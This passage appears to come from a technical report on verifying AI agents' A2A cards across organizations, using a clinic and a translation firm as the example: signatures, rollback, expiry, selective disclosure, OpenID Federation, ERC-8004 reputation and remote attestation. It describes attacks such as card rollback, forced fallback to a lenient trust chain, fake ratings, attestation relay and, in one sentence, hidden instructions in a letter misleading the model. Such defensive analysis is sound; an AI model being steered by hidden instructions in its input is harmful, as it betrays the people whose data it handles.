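If the clinic stores trusted keys for 50 partners and accepts a card when any of their keys verifies its signature, one partner could sign a card in another's name. For the related token format, Sheffer and colleagues require that the key belong to the issuer named in the token. A2A has no such rule for the provider named in a card. AG2's standard key lookup receives the key identifier and the key address but not the name of the expected firm, so the clinic should set up a separate check for each partner.

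### What a valid signature proves

People might draw three different conclusions from the words "signature valid":

| Conclusion | What the clinic needs besides the signature | How the conclusion can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the text since someone signed it | Nothing, if its software checks correctly | Someone breaks the algorithm |
| The translation firm signed it | A trust anchor for the firm's key | An impostor signed it and supplied the key |
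| The firm keeps no copies | Evidence about how the firm's system runs | The firm signed the promise and keeps copies anyway |

A signature by itself shows only that the text is unaltered. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* presents signatures as a way to verify that a card comes from "the claimed provider", but this works only if the client can already reliably recognize the provider's key. Ghumare is more careful, and writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity.

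Even with a trust anchor, the clinic learns only that the card was signed with the firm's key, possibly by a thief or by a server that signs automatically. AG2's server can rewrite a card for each request and sign the result, which helps a firm show different clients different cards. Someone who breaks into such a server may be able to get a false promise signed without copying the key. AG2 recommends keeping the key outside the server process where possible. That protects the key from theft, but the server can still request signatures.

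### Old cards that still pass

A valid signature also doesn't show that the card is the latest one. In a rollback, the clinic's agent receives an old card that is unaltered and whose signature still verifies with the firm's key, so the agent completes all seven steps without an error.

Jones leaves protection against replayed messages to the application and suggests giving each message a unique identifier so that the recipient can reject repeats. That works for a payment order but not for an agent card, which clients are supposed to read many times.

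A clinic can also end up with an old card without any attack. A2A recommends that servers give each card a tag, which a client can send back to check whether the card has changed. The server can derive the tag from a hash of the card (a short fingerprint of its contents) or from its `version` field. But Google Cloud defines that field as the version of the agent, and a firm can withdraw a promise without releasing a new version of its software. If the tag depends only on the version, the server reports that nothing has changed, and the clinic keeps the old card. Deriving the tag from a hash avoids this.

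### Lessons from software updates

Software updates have the same problem, because an attacker can offer an old version that has a valid signature and a known security hole. In *A Look in the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues studied ten popular package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten had weaknesses that a malicious mirror (a server that passes on copies of the software) could exploit. The researchers also applied to run official mirrors for five Linux distributions using false credentials. All five accepted them, and agent registries may be no harder to get into.

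The Update Framework (TUF), which Cappos and others developed afterwards, combines three protections against old files.

The first is a version number that can only increase. The client remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If the clinic has accepted revision 14 of the firm's card, it will reject revision 13. This doesn't protect a new client, or the clinic if an attacker withholds revision 15.

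TUF also puts an expiry date inside the signed text, which limits how long anyone can use an old file, even against a new client. But a file that is valid for a year can still be many months out of date.

The third protection is a small signed timestamp file that expires quickly, so the publisher renews it often. It leads the client to the current versions of the other files, so an attacker can't hide a new version for longer than the timestamp is valid. A server needs constant access to the timestamp key, but the keys that sign the content can stay offline. A thief who steals only the timestamp key can therefore delay updates but can't forge them. For agent cards, the firm could sign a daily statement that revision 14 is current, include the card's hash, and keep the card's signing key in a safe.

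A2A has none of the three:

| Protection | What it would prevent | What an A2A 1.0 card has |
|---|---|---|
| Version number that may only rise | Giving a returning client an older card | A `version` field for the agent, with no rule that clients reject lower numbers |
| Signed expiry date | Using an old card indefinitely | No standard field |
| Frequently renewed timestamp | Hiding a new card from clients | None; the server can set a caching period, but the card's signature doesn't cover it |

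The caching period helps honest servers avoid outdated copies, but a malicious registry can set any period it likes.

A2A forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys. A firm could therefore withdraw an old card by revoking the key that signed it and signing the new card with a different one. But the rules on card signing don't specify how a client finds out that a key has been revoked. A client would detect the revocation if it downloaded the firm's keys before each check, but not if it relied on a copy stored when the contract was signed.

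A firm and its clients could also add an expiry date themselves. Jones gives a hypothetical example in which the signature's header contains an expiry time and marks it as critical. Software that doesn't understand a critical entry has to treat the signature as invalid. This makes the date hard to ignore, but clients that haven't added support for it would reject the card even before it expired. If the firm put the date in an ordinary A2A extension instead, those clients could still read the card, but they could also ignore the date.

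### How long a withdrawn card stays acceptable

Suppose the firm signs a card on day 0 and withdraws it on day 3 because the firm has started to keep copies. A client that fetches the card from the firm gets the new one, but an attacker or an outdated cache can keep supplying the old one until it expires. If cards are valid for 30 days, the old card stays acceptable for 27 days after the firm withdraws it. If the firm instead issues a new card every day, each valid for 24 hours, the old card stays acceptable for at most one day.

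A clinic that sends 40 letters a day could send up to 1,080 letters under a withdrawn promise in one case and about 40 in the other. A2A currently has no expiry date for agent cards, so the number has no upper limit there.

A short validity period takes little extra computing, because signing a card is almost instant. The bigger drawbacks are that the firm must keep a key available for frequent signing and risks an outage if it can't renew the card before it expires. Strict clients would then stop sending work, even though nothing is wrong with the promise.

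The firm can leave a margin for outages by renewing each card before it expires. Let $V$ be how long each card is valid and $R$ the time between renewals. If the signing service fails just before a renewal, clients still have a valid card for $V - R$. A withdrawn card stays acceptable for between $V - R$ and $V$, depending on when the firm last renewed it. Each extra hour of margin therefore means a withdrawn card can stay acceptable for an hour longer.

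| Validity | Renewal | Signatures per year | Longest a withdrawn card stays acceptable | Outage that clients are sure not to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every 15 days | About 24 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 4 days | Daily | 365 | 4 days | 3 days |
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 730 | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 17,520 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

Suppose the signing service fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody repairs it until 9 a.m. on Monday. With 24-hour cards, the clinic could lose the firm as a partner from 6 a.m. on Saturday, 51 hours before the repair. Four-day cards would last through the weekend. The clinic's software shouldn't accept expired cards during an outage, because an attacker could then cause an outage to keep an old card in use.

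Published proposals vary widely in how long an agent's certificate or card stays valid. An example in the IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an early draft, gives an agent's certificate a lifetime of one hour. The sample card in *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) is valid for 366 days. If its issuer withdrew it on day 3, it would stay acceptable for another 363 days unless clients had some other way to learn of the withdrawal.

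Nandakumar and Jennings recommend that issuers provide a way to revoke cards, and suggest short validity periods, a status list that clients can check, or notifications to clients. With a status list, a card can stay valid for a long time and still be revoked quickly, but the client needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. If it accepts the card anyway, an attacker can keep a revoked card in use by blocking the request. If it refuses the card, an outage of the list stops work just as an expired card would.

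For letters with a diagnosis, keeping the card valid for one to four days seems a reasonable compromise, since the clinic can use a human translator during a longer outage. The firm sets the expiry date for all its clients, but if the card also included a signing date, the clinic could apply a stricter limit to its most sensitive letters.

### Hiding part of a card

A public card shows everyone the firm's skills, addresses and login methods. The firm may want to show some of these only to certain clients, but deleting a field from a signed card invalidates the signature. *SD Agent*, an Internet-Draft (a working document for possible internet standards), proposes a format called SD-Card that lets an agent withhold fields without invalidating the signature. The February 2026 version expired on September 1, and its examples use a card layout from before A2A 1.0.

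A registry, not the agent's owner, issues and signs the SD-Card. For each field that the agent may want to hide, the process works as follows:

1. The registry combines the field's name and contents with a random value, called a salt, and computes a hash.
2. It puts the hash in the card in place of the field, and signs the card.
3. To reveal the field, the agent sends the salt, name and contents along with the card.
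4. The client computes the hash again and checks that it is in the signed card.

The salt prevents a client from guessing likely contents and testing them against the hash. The draft's examples wrongly reuse one salt for every field, although its privacy protection depends on using different salts. Under its instructions, the registry also hashes the encoded text while the client hashes the decoded text, so software that followed them literally would reject genuine cards.

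Whether the clinic can tell a hidden promise from a removed one depends on who left it out:

| What happened | What the clinic sees |
|---|---|
| The agent withheld the promise | A signed hash with no matching contents |
| Someone deleted the hash as well | An invalid signature |
| The registry issued a card without the promise | A complete, valid card |
| Someone presented a card from before the promise existed | A complete, valid card with an older date |

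The clinic can detect that an agent is withholding something, but not what. An unmatched hash could stand for a storage promise or a list of file formats. The standard SD-Card builds on also lets issuers add decoy hashes that stand for nothing, so there may be fewer hidden fields than unmatched hashes. The draft allows a registry to issue separate cards for different audiences, so a promise can be absent from the clinic's card without leaving a trace.

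A storage promise written in the card's description can't be hidden, because the description is always visible. A promise in a machine-readable extension would be easier for software to check but also easier to withhold. The sample card hides the capabilities field, which contains the extensions, and the draft's suggested policy doesn't reveal that field to the public. In the sample, all the capabilities share one hash, so an agent that reveals them can't leave out just the storage promise.

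SD-Card also requires the agent to prove that it holds the card's private key, and clients must reject proofs more than five minutes old. This makes it hard for someone else to reuse a stolen card, but it doesn't show that the card is current, because an agent can produce a fresh proof for an old card that hasn't expired.

If the clinic's required minimum includes a storage promise, its agent should ask for that field and send no letter until it has checked the contents. A registry could help by making restrictions permanently visible and including an explicit "no promise" entry where a firm makes none. Clients could then reject as faulty any card that has neither a restriction nor a "no promise" entry, without guessing what it once contained.

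## Choosing whose word to accept across organizations

A contract can give the clinic the translation firm's key, but the clinic's agent may also find firms that the clinic has never dealt with. To accept such a firm's card, the clinic needs someone it already trusts to vouch for the firm. Four arrangements for this differ in who vouches, what they vouch for, and how much damage one bad member can do.

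| Arrangement | Who vouches | For what | What one bad member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Any certificate authority the client accepts | A key belongs to a domain | A bad authority can vouch for an impostor of almost any site |
| SPIFFE federation | Each organization, for its own software | A program belongs to that organization | It can give false identities to its own programs |
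| OpenID Federation | A central authority and those it authorizes | Membership, keys, and declarations within set limits | A bad intermediary can admit false members below it |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who registers or leaves feedback | Registration, ratings and outside checks | It can create many identities and praise itself |

Of the four, only OpenID Federation has a built-in way to restrict what members declare about themselves.

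### DigiNotar and the weakest authority

Web browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, most of which can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Google wasn't a DigiNotar customer, but browsers accepted the certificate anyway. The security firm Fox-IT found signs that someone had used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

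DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and didn't tell the public. The Google certificate became public in late August, when the Chrome browser warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys to expect for Google's own sites, much as the clinic might store a key from a contract. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had also used DigiNotar and had to replace its certificates quickly.

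The weakest authority a client accepts therefore sets the level of protection for every site. Suppose each authority independently has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. A client that accepts 50 authorities has a 39% chance that at least one has a serious break-in within the year, while a client that accepts three has a 3% chance. The clinic should keep its list short and accept each authority only for the kind of partner it knows about.

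Google engineers responded to such failures with Certificate Transparency, which Chrome has required for new certificates since 2018. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, typically within a day. Chrome rejects a certificate that comes without enough of these promises. A domain's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, and the logs use a data structure that lets outsiders detect a deleted or altered entry.

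A false certificate still works until somebody notices it and browsers stop accepting it. The logs make an attack easier to discover, which discourages attackers and careless authorities, but they don't block it.

A2A has no such log. If it did, the translation firm could spot a card that an impostor published in its name, and the clinic could see when a promise disappeared from the firm's card. But the log wouldn't expose a false promise. Google can recognize a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, whereas nobody outside the firm knows whether it keeps letters.

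### Exchanging keys in pairs

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving each running program an identity that its own organization signs. Each organization controls a "trust domain", and the keys with authority over that domain form its "bundle". To federate, the clinic and the firm fetch each other's bundles and use them to check the identities of each other's programs. NHIMG's *SPIFFE federation shows where workload identity trust stops* explains that the two sides never share private keys, so neither can issue identities for the other.

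This limits the damage from a break-in. A thief with the firm's signing key could impersonate the firm's programs but not those of the clinic's other partners, provided the clinic uses each bundle only for the domain it belongs to. SPIFFE strongly advises against using the same key in several domains.

The clinic still has to make sure that the bundle came from the firm. SPIFFE allows either a web certificate or a SPIFFE identity to authenticate the address that supplies the bundle. If the clinic relies on a web certificate, a failure like DigiNotar's could lead it to accept a false bundle. If it relies on a SPIFFE identity, it needs to get the firm's first bundle from somewhere else. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, supports both methods in its agent directory, according to its *Federation Bundle Profiles*.

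Pairwise exchange gets harder to manage as the number of organizations grows. Ten organizations that all deal with each other need 45 relationships, and 200 need 19,900. SPIFFE federation also verifies only identity, so the clinic would know that it had reached the firm's agent but not what that agent does with letters.

### How OpenID Federation builds a chain

OpenID Federation replaces most of these pairwise relationships with a shared authority. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg et al., 2026), the first final version, came out in February. In May, *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones et al., 2026) separated the general rules from those for particular login protocols, so that other protocols can use the general rules. Research and academic federations have used this kind of trust mechanism for more than a decade.

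Suppose a health federation has admitted an association of translation firms, and the association has admitted the firm. The clinic accepts the federation as a trust anchor and already has its public key from a reliable source. The clinic's software then works through these steps:

1. It fetches the firm's signed statement about itself, which contains the firm's keys and declarations and the association's address.
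2. It fetches the association's signed statement about the firm, which confirms the firm's keys.
3. It fetches the federation's signed statement about the association, which confirms the association's keys.
4. It checks the federation's signature with the key it already had, the association's with the keys the federation confirmed, and the firm's with the keys the association confirmed.

Every statement has an expiry date, and the chain expires as soon as any of its statements does. If the federation's statement is valid for 30 days, the association's for seven and the firm's for one, the clinic has to refresh the chain after a day. The specification defines no revocation process because members are supposed to recheck chains regularly. If the association expels the firm, the clinic may not find out until the association's old statement expires, so the association, like a firm that signs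 cards, has to choose between fast withdrawal and tolerance of outages.

Hedberg and colleagues avoid using web certificates to sign these statements because systems differ in which authorities they accept, and because supposedly trustworthy certificates have been compromised. Avoiding them also means a hacked certificate authority can't use its signature to admit anyone to the health federation.

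Someone who steals the association's key can still admit invented firms, and with the federation's key they can admit anyone. A superior can limit the damage from a bad intermediary by restricting how many levels may exist below it, which domain names its members may use, and which types of member it may admit. For example, the health federation could prevent the association from admitting a fake hospital.

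### Limiting the firm's declared data uses

A superior can also attach a policy to the declarations of everyone below it. Here is an example with an invented member type, `remote_agent`, and an invented field, `data_uses`. The specification allows communities to define new types, but agents have no standard field for data uses yet.

The firm declares that it uses letters for translation, quality review and model training. The federation's statement about the association contains this policy:

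```json
"metadata_policy": {
  "remote_agent": {
    "data_uses": {
      "subset_of": ["translation", "quality_review", "billing"],
      "essential": true
    }
  }
}
```

The association is stricter and allows only translation and billing. The clinic's software combines the two policies by keeping the values on both lists, then removes everything else from the firm's declaration:

| | Translation | Quality review | Billing | Model training |
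|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation allows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Association allows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Firm declares | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Yes | No | No | No |

The association can't loosen the federation's policy. If the association added model training to its own list, the result would stay the same, because the federation's list doesn't include it. If the two policies contradict each other, the whole chain is invalid.

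The `essential` line stops the firm from avoiding the policy by leaving the field out. Without that line, the software would skip the check when the field is missing, and the clinic would see no limit. The association can't switch the requirement off, because the field is mandatory if any policy in the chain requires it.

Some policies can add to a declaration as well as narrow it. If a federation had a field for safeguards and used the `add` operator to put "human approval" into it, the clinic would see that promise for every member, including firms with no reviewer. `superset_of` is safer because it checks that the firm itself listed the safeguard, but it must be combined with `essential`, or the firm could omit the field.

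Narrowing can also mislead. In the example, the firm declared that it trains models on letters. After the policy narrows that declaration, the clinic's software receives only "translation", even though the firm's system hasn't changed. Hedberg and colleagues make the firm responsible for checking that it can comply with the narrowed declaration, but the clinic can't see whether the firm did so.

The clinic should therefore compare the firm's original statement with the result and ask about anything the policy removed. A federation could also avoid the problem by giving each firm a single data-use category and checking it with the `one_of` operator. That operator rejects a forbidden value instead of deleting it, so a firm that trains on letters would visibly fail the check.

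### Trust marks

OpenID Federation has trust marks for claims that need an outside judgment. A trust mark is a signed statement from an accredited issuer that a member meets a defined set of requirements. One example in the specification certifies that a service follows rules for managing underage users' data, so a mark can cover a restriction as well as an identity.

The organization that owns a mark can let others issue it. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where a government requires the inspection and private companies carry it out. A health authority could define a "no retention" mark and authorize several auditors to issue it.

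To check such a mark, the clinic first builds a chain to the auditor, then checks the auditor's signature, the expiry date, and that the mark names the firm. It should also look out for three permissive options:

- **No expiry date.** The expiry date is optional, and a mark without one never expires. The example for under-age users has none. Issuers can run a service that tells clients whether a mark is still valid, but then the clinic has to ask it. Otherwise, a withdrawn mark still allows a rollback.
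- **Open issuance.** A trust anchor lists who may issue each mark, but an empty list means that anyone may.
- **Self-signed marks.** A federation may let members sign marks for themselves, which adds nothing to an ordinary claim.

The clinic's required minimum should specify both the mark and the issuers the clinic accepts. Otherwise, the firm could meet that minimum with a mark from any issuer it chose.

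### When the most lenient path counts

The firm may belong to more than one federation. Suppose it is also a direct member of a business-services federation that allows model training, and the clinic accepts both federations for different purposes. The clinic's software can then find two valid chains:

| Chain | Data uses after the policy |
|---|---|
| Health federation → association → firm | Translation |
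| Business federation → firm | Translation, quality review, model training |

The specification leaves the choice of chain to the client and mentions preferring the shorter one as one simple rule. Here, that rule selects the weaker limit. The firm can also attach a chain to its signed messages, so if a client accepts whichever chain it receives, the firm can send the lenient one.

An outsider could cause the same result through a forced fallback, by blocking access to the health federation's server so that only the business chain remains. That chain would pass every signature check.

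Different paths within a single federation can also cause this. Hedberg and colleagues warn that if two intermediaries set different policies, the result for a member below both depends on which path the client uses. They leave it to the federation's designers to make sure every path works as intended, and suggest avoiding the ambiguity with a tree structure, where each member has only one path to the top.

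The clinic should decide in advance which federation's policy must apply to letters with a diagnosis, and refuse if no valid chain leads there. This is safer than trying to find every valid chain and applying the strictest result, because the clinic finds the firm's superiors from a list in the firm's own statement, and the firm can leave the association off that list. The clinic should also tell the firm which chain it relied on, so that the firm can't later claim the business federation's rules applied.

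Browsers had the same weakness in 2011. They accepted a certificate for Google if it chained to any authority they trusted, even if Google had chosen a different one.

### Reputation in a public registry

*ERC-8004* takes the opposite approach and lets anyone join. It is a proposed extension of A2A for organizations with no existing trust between them (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). It uses the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single organization controls. Its contracts have been live there since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

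Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard has three registries. The identity registry records agents and their descriptions, the reputation registry collects feedback, and the validation registry records checks by outsiders. Possible checks include repeating the agent's work, asking a trusted judge, or relying on hardware evidence. If an agent sends a letter to another firm's agent for translation, repeating the translation wouldn't show whether the firm kept the letter.

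Anyone can read the feedback, but the registry doesn't calculate an official score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the registry leaves outside services to handle scoring and protect against Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities to gain influence. The standard warns against averaging everyone's feedback, and each client is supposed to choose whose feedback to count.

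Little of the feedback comes with evidence of a real transaction. *AgentValve* cites a study of three blockchains in which more than 98% of the feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. If a client requires a score of at least 90, a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above that threshold on all three blockchains. Submitting a record costs a median of about $0.055 on Ethereum, so 100 fake ratings would cost about $5.50.

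Outside scoring services don't solve this, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, because they rely on the same feedback. The clinic could count only ratings from hospitals it knows, which would exclude most fake ratings. But it would need a reliable way to identify those hospitals, and might find that none of them has used the firm.

Owners can also transfer registrations, because the identity registry uses a token standard that allows it. Someone could buy a well-rated registration and run a different agent under it, and a client that looks only at past ratings would not notice. The clinic should discount ratings from before the last change of owner.

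### Identity schemes for agents

Several projects are adapting these ideas to agents. They mostly use verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements about a person, organization or piece of software.

**AGNTCY** puts an agent's A2A card inside a signed credential called an Agent Badge. An organization can base the agent's identity on its existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, or issue the identity itself. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* states that verifying a badge shows where it came from, and that trusting its issuer is a separate decision. The clinic would therefore learn little more from the translation firm's self-issued badge than from a signed card.

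**InterSAGE** (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) spreads the vouching across several parties. It proposes an identity card that separately binds an agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment context. Someone who took over the operator's systems still couldn't pass off different code as the original developer's. The companies that distribute or provide skills and tools also issue credentials for them. If the translation firm bought its medical-translation skill from a software company, that company could confirm the sale, but it would have a commercial reason to praise its own product. InterSAGE is a design so far, and Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

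**OpenAgenet** is closer to central accreditation. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a network in which registrars check applicants' evidence, a Root service accepts or rejects each applicant, and authorized search services return signed results. A committee can decide who may run the registrars and search services. Each search service covers only certain fields, so one authorized for manufacturing shouldn't offer the clinic a medical translator. The project has a prototype and a public pilot. Xu, Li and colleagues have submitted the design as an Internet-Draft, *Trust-Governed Resource Identity and Discovery Architecture for OpenAgenet* (2026).

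**ARD**, the Agentic Resource Discovery specification, ties an agent's name to its publisher's web domain. Bu, Guha and Smith published the current proposal, *ARD Specification*, in August 2026. An entry can include a trust manifest, with information about who published the entry and what they attest to. According to *ARD Trust Manifest*, the domain in the publisher's cryptographic identity has to match the publisher part of the entry's name. An impostor therefore can't list an agent under the translation firm's name using an identity from another domain. The rule doesn't help if the impostor registers a similar-looking domain and uses it in both places.

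Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party skill attestation for A2A but leave open how a client should choose attesters. OpenID Federation could fill that gap. For example, a health federation could list the organizations allowed to certify medical translation, and a clinic would need only the federation's key to check any of them.

It's too early to know which of these approaches organizations will adopt. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds no clear winner in agent identity and delegation. Edwards heads two companies in this field, but the conclusion doesn't favour either of them. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth is the most downloaded of the identity efforts, but it identifies only the agent making a request, not whom it acts for or what it may do.

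In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* groups the initiative with frameworks for identity, delegation and governance.

### Certifying a restriction

Most of these agent schemes establish who is responsible for an agent, and some also establish what it can do. None appears to have a working programme that certifies a restriction, such as "stores no letters", separately from the agent's identity.

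Admitting a member wouldn't settle whether to accept its word either, and agent protocols barely cover admission. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols, including A2A, MCP and ERC-8004, in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that none had a full process for admitting and removing members. They also note that Amazon's agent registry, which companies already use in production, has no way to verify what an agent can do.

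A few formats could carry a certified restriction:

| Format | What it could tell the clinic | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Federation trust mark | An accredited auditor found that the firm keeps no letters | A mark for agents and auditors to grant it |
| ARD trust manifest | The firm claims to meet a named privacy standard | A check that the claim is true |
| A2A skill attestation | An outsider tested the translation skill | Coverage of restrictions, and adoption by A2A |
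| ERC-8004 validation registry | An outsider checked some of the agent's work | An agreed test for restrictions |

Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* presents the trust manifest as a way to meet compliance standards such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That is useful if a client knows who vouches for the claim. A proposal on Ethereum's standards site would give each agent a security risk score from 0 to 100. A single score makes agents easy to compare, but a firm could earn a good score for well-protected servers and still keep every letter on them.

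Companies can already hire auditors to certify how they handle data. The certificate usually covers a company's processes over a past period, and a client agent may have no automatic way to match it to a particular agent card. The clinic could ask the translation firm for a recent audit report and have a person read it before adding the firm to its list.

### Accreditation or reputation

The case for central accreditation is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. An accreditor can inspect the firm before the clinic sends its first letter and expel the firm after a violation. Without an accreditor, each clinic would have to repeat the inspection, and most lack the expertise.

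However, an accreditor can be careless or too lenient towards the firms that pay it, and its mistakes affect everyone who relies on it. Its fees can also keep small firms out. A $10,000 annual fee would add $0.20 per letter for a firm that translates 50,000 letters a year and $20 for one that translates 500. The clinic might then lose the small firms that translate Somali. Several competing accreditors could lower the price, but if clinics accepted all of them equally, firms could choose the least demanding one.

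Decentralized reputation has no gatekeeper, so new firms can join immediately. The information comes from customers instead of an inspector who visits once a year. Google argues in its ARD announcement that the agent ecosystem works best when it is open and decentralized.

The usual objection is that fake customers are easy to create, as the ERC-8004 figures show. *AgentValve* proposes that agents extend only limited trust to one another, so creating more fake agents doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. This could make fake ratings much less effective.

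Even honest ratings can't show whether the firm keeps letters, though, because its customers don't know. A hospital can tell whether a translation was accurate and on time, so its rating is good evidence of both. But the rating will be the same whether or not the firm stored the letter, unless a leak later reveals it. An auditor with access to the firm's systems has a chance of finding out earlier.

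For restrictions, accreditation therefore seems the better choice, despite its drawbacks. De Rossi and colleagues want security to rise with the value at risk, and contrast ordering a pizza with a medical diagnosis. For letters with a diagnosis, the clinic could require translation firms to have a mark from a named auditor, then use ratings to choose among those that do. Ratings alone would be enough for public leaflets, where storage doesn't matter.

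## Checking that a claimed restriction holds in the running system

A mark from a good auditor is evidence that the translation firm kept no letters when the auditor visited, but the firm could install different software the next day. Remote attestation can give the clinic newer evidence. Hardware in the firm's server signs a description of the program the server has loaded, and the clinic's software checks that description before it sends a letter.

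### Who does what in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) describes three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. Here, the attester is the firm's server and the relying party is the clinic. The verifier can be an outside service or the clinic's own software. In one of the RFC's examples, which is close to this case, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a system not known to be in a good state.

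The verifier needs information from two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's maker, vouches for the key that signs the evidence. A reference value provider publishes what the evidence should look like for an acceptable program. If the firm provides the reference values itself, a match shows only that the firm runs the program it published. Someone the clinic trusts still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published value.

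The evidence usually comes from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. In many designs the processor also encrypts the enclave's memory.

The verifier's result can reach the clinic in two ways. In the passport model, the firm collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each client. In the background-check model, the clinic receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, considers the background check essential where freshness matters most, and the passport better for speed or when the clinic can't reach the verifier. A passport can go out of date just as an agent card can, so it needs a short validity period. With a background check, an outside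 verifier learns which firms the clinic deals with, and when. A clinic that runs its own verifier avoids both problems but must keep the reference values current.

### One exchange, from challenge to letter

Suppose the firm runs its translation program in an enclave. Designs differ in detail, but an exchange could go like this:

1. The clinic's software sends a fresh random number $N$ as a challenge.
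2. The server's hardware has already computed a hash of the program when it loaded it. This hash is the measurement, $m$.
3. Inside the enclave, the program creates a key pair for the connection, with public key $K$. It gives the hardware the value $d = H(N, K)$, where $H$ is a hash function.
4. The hardware signs $m$, $d$ and its firmware version $v$ with an attestation key that the firm shouldn't be able to extract.
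5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, looks for $m$ among the reference values, and rejects $v$ if it is too old.
6. The verifier computes $d$ again from the clinic's own challenge and the key in use on the clinic's connection. The two values must match.
7. The clinic sends the letter over that connection.

The random number rules out evidence signed before the challenge, because nobody could have signed a number the clinic hadn't chosen yet. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older than the signature. Here $m$ describes the program as it was when the server loaded it, perhaps weeks ago.

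Step 6 ties the evidence to the connection. Suppose the firm has one server running the published program and another that keeps letters. Without $K$ in the evidence, the second server could forward the clinic's challenge to the first and return the first server's answer. The signature, the random number and the measurement would all be correct, and the clinic would send its letter to the wrong machine. Step 6 also catches a gateway at the firm that decrypts letters on their way to the enclave, since the gateway doesn't have the private key.

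Real products have got this binding wrong. In March 2026, researchers reported such a weakness to the mailing list of the group that maintains TLS. It is now in the public vulnerability database as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, the evidence was not linked to an "exporter", a value that both ends derive from their own TLS connection.

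Other designs bind the evidence differently. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which uses the server's temporary half of the key material, $Y$, from the TLS handshake:

$$b = H(\mathrm{Encode}(\text{server-role tag}, \text{group}, Y))$$

The "group" is the mathematical structure the two sides chose for their key exchange. The client computes $b$ from its own handshake and compares it with the value in the evidence. Anyone could copy the public value $Y$, so TLSLatch produces evidence only for a $Y$ that belongs to an active connection on the same protected machine. Its main advantage is that existing server programs need no changes. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead relies on a key that only components on the same machine can derive. If the evidence came from another machine, the challenge inside it doesn't decrypt.

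No agreed standard exists yet. As of September 2026, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists several competing drafts, so the clinic and the firm would have to choose a method together and probably define their own A2A extension to request it.

### What attestation can show about the firm's three promises

| Promise | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
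| The agent stores nothing | The loaded program has no code that saves letters, and the enclave has no disk | What happens to text the program sends elsewhere |
| It passes nothing on | The program connects only to listed addresses | What the recipients do with the text |
| A person approves what goes out | The program releases a translation only after someone approves it with a particular key | Whether anyone read the translation |

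The storage promise fits best if the whole translation happens inside the enclave. If the program sends the letter to a language model at another company, the clinic has evidence about the program but not about the company running the model.

For the promise about passing data on, the published code can show that the program sends the terminology company only single terms and checks the company's server for attestation before sending anything. The clinic then relies on the terminology company's enclave as well as the firm's.

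Human approval is the hardest restriction to check. Birkholz and colleagues mention login devices that check a fingerprint and use attestation to show a website that the device is genuine. A similar device could show that a particular reviewer pressed "approve", but not whether they had read the letter carefully, so a reviewer who approves 300 letters an hour would still pass the check.

A measurement can identify the exact language model, down to the last parameter, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave. People have to test how well the model translates the clinic's unusual letters and whether hidden instructions in a letter could mislead it. Attestation then confirms that the tested model is the one in use.

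An agent's model, tools and policies may also change after the check, while the connection stays open, as Jiang and Wang (2025) note in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*. They would require fresh evidence of the agent's current configuration and its platform before each high-impact action. The IETF draft *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026) describes tokens that could carry such evidence. Mihalcea cautions that frequent checks shorten the time a change can go undetected but can't eliminate it, because a change can always come just after a check.

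Frequent checks can add little delay. In one experiment with AI agents, described in the next part, producing evidence took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. At that speed, a clinic that sent 40 letters a day and asked for fresh evidence each time would wait about four extra seconds a day.

### Attested audits, guardrails and phones

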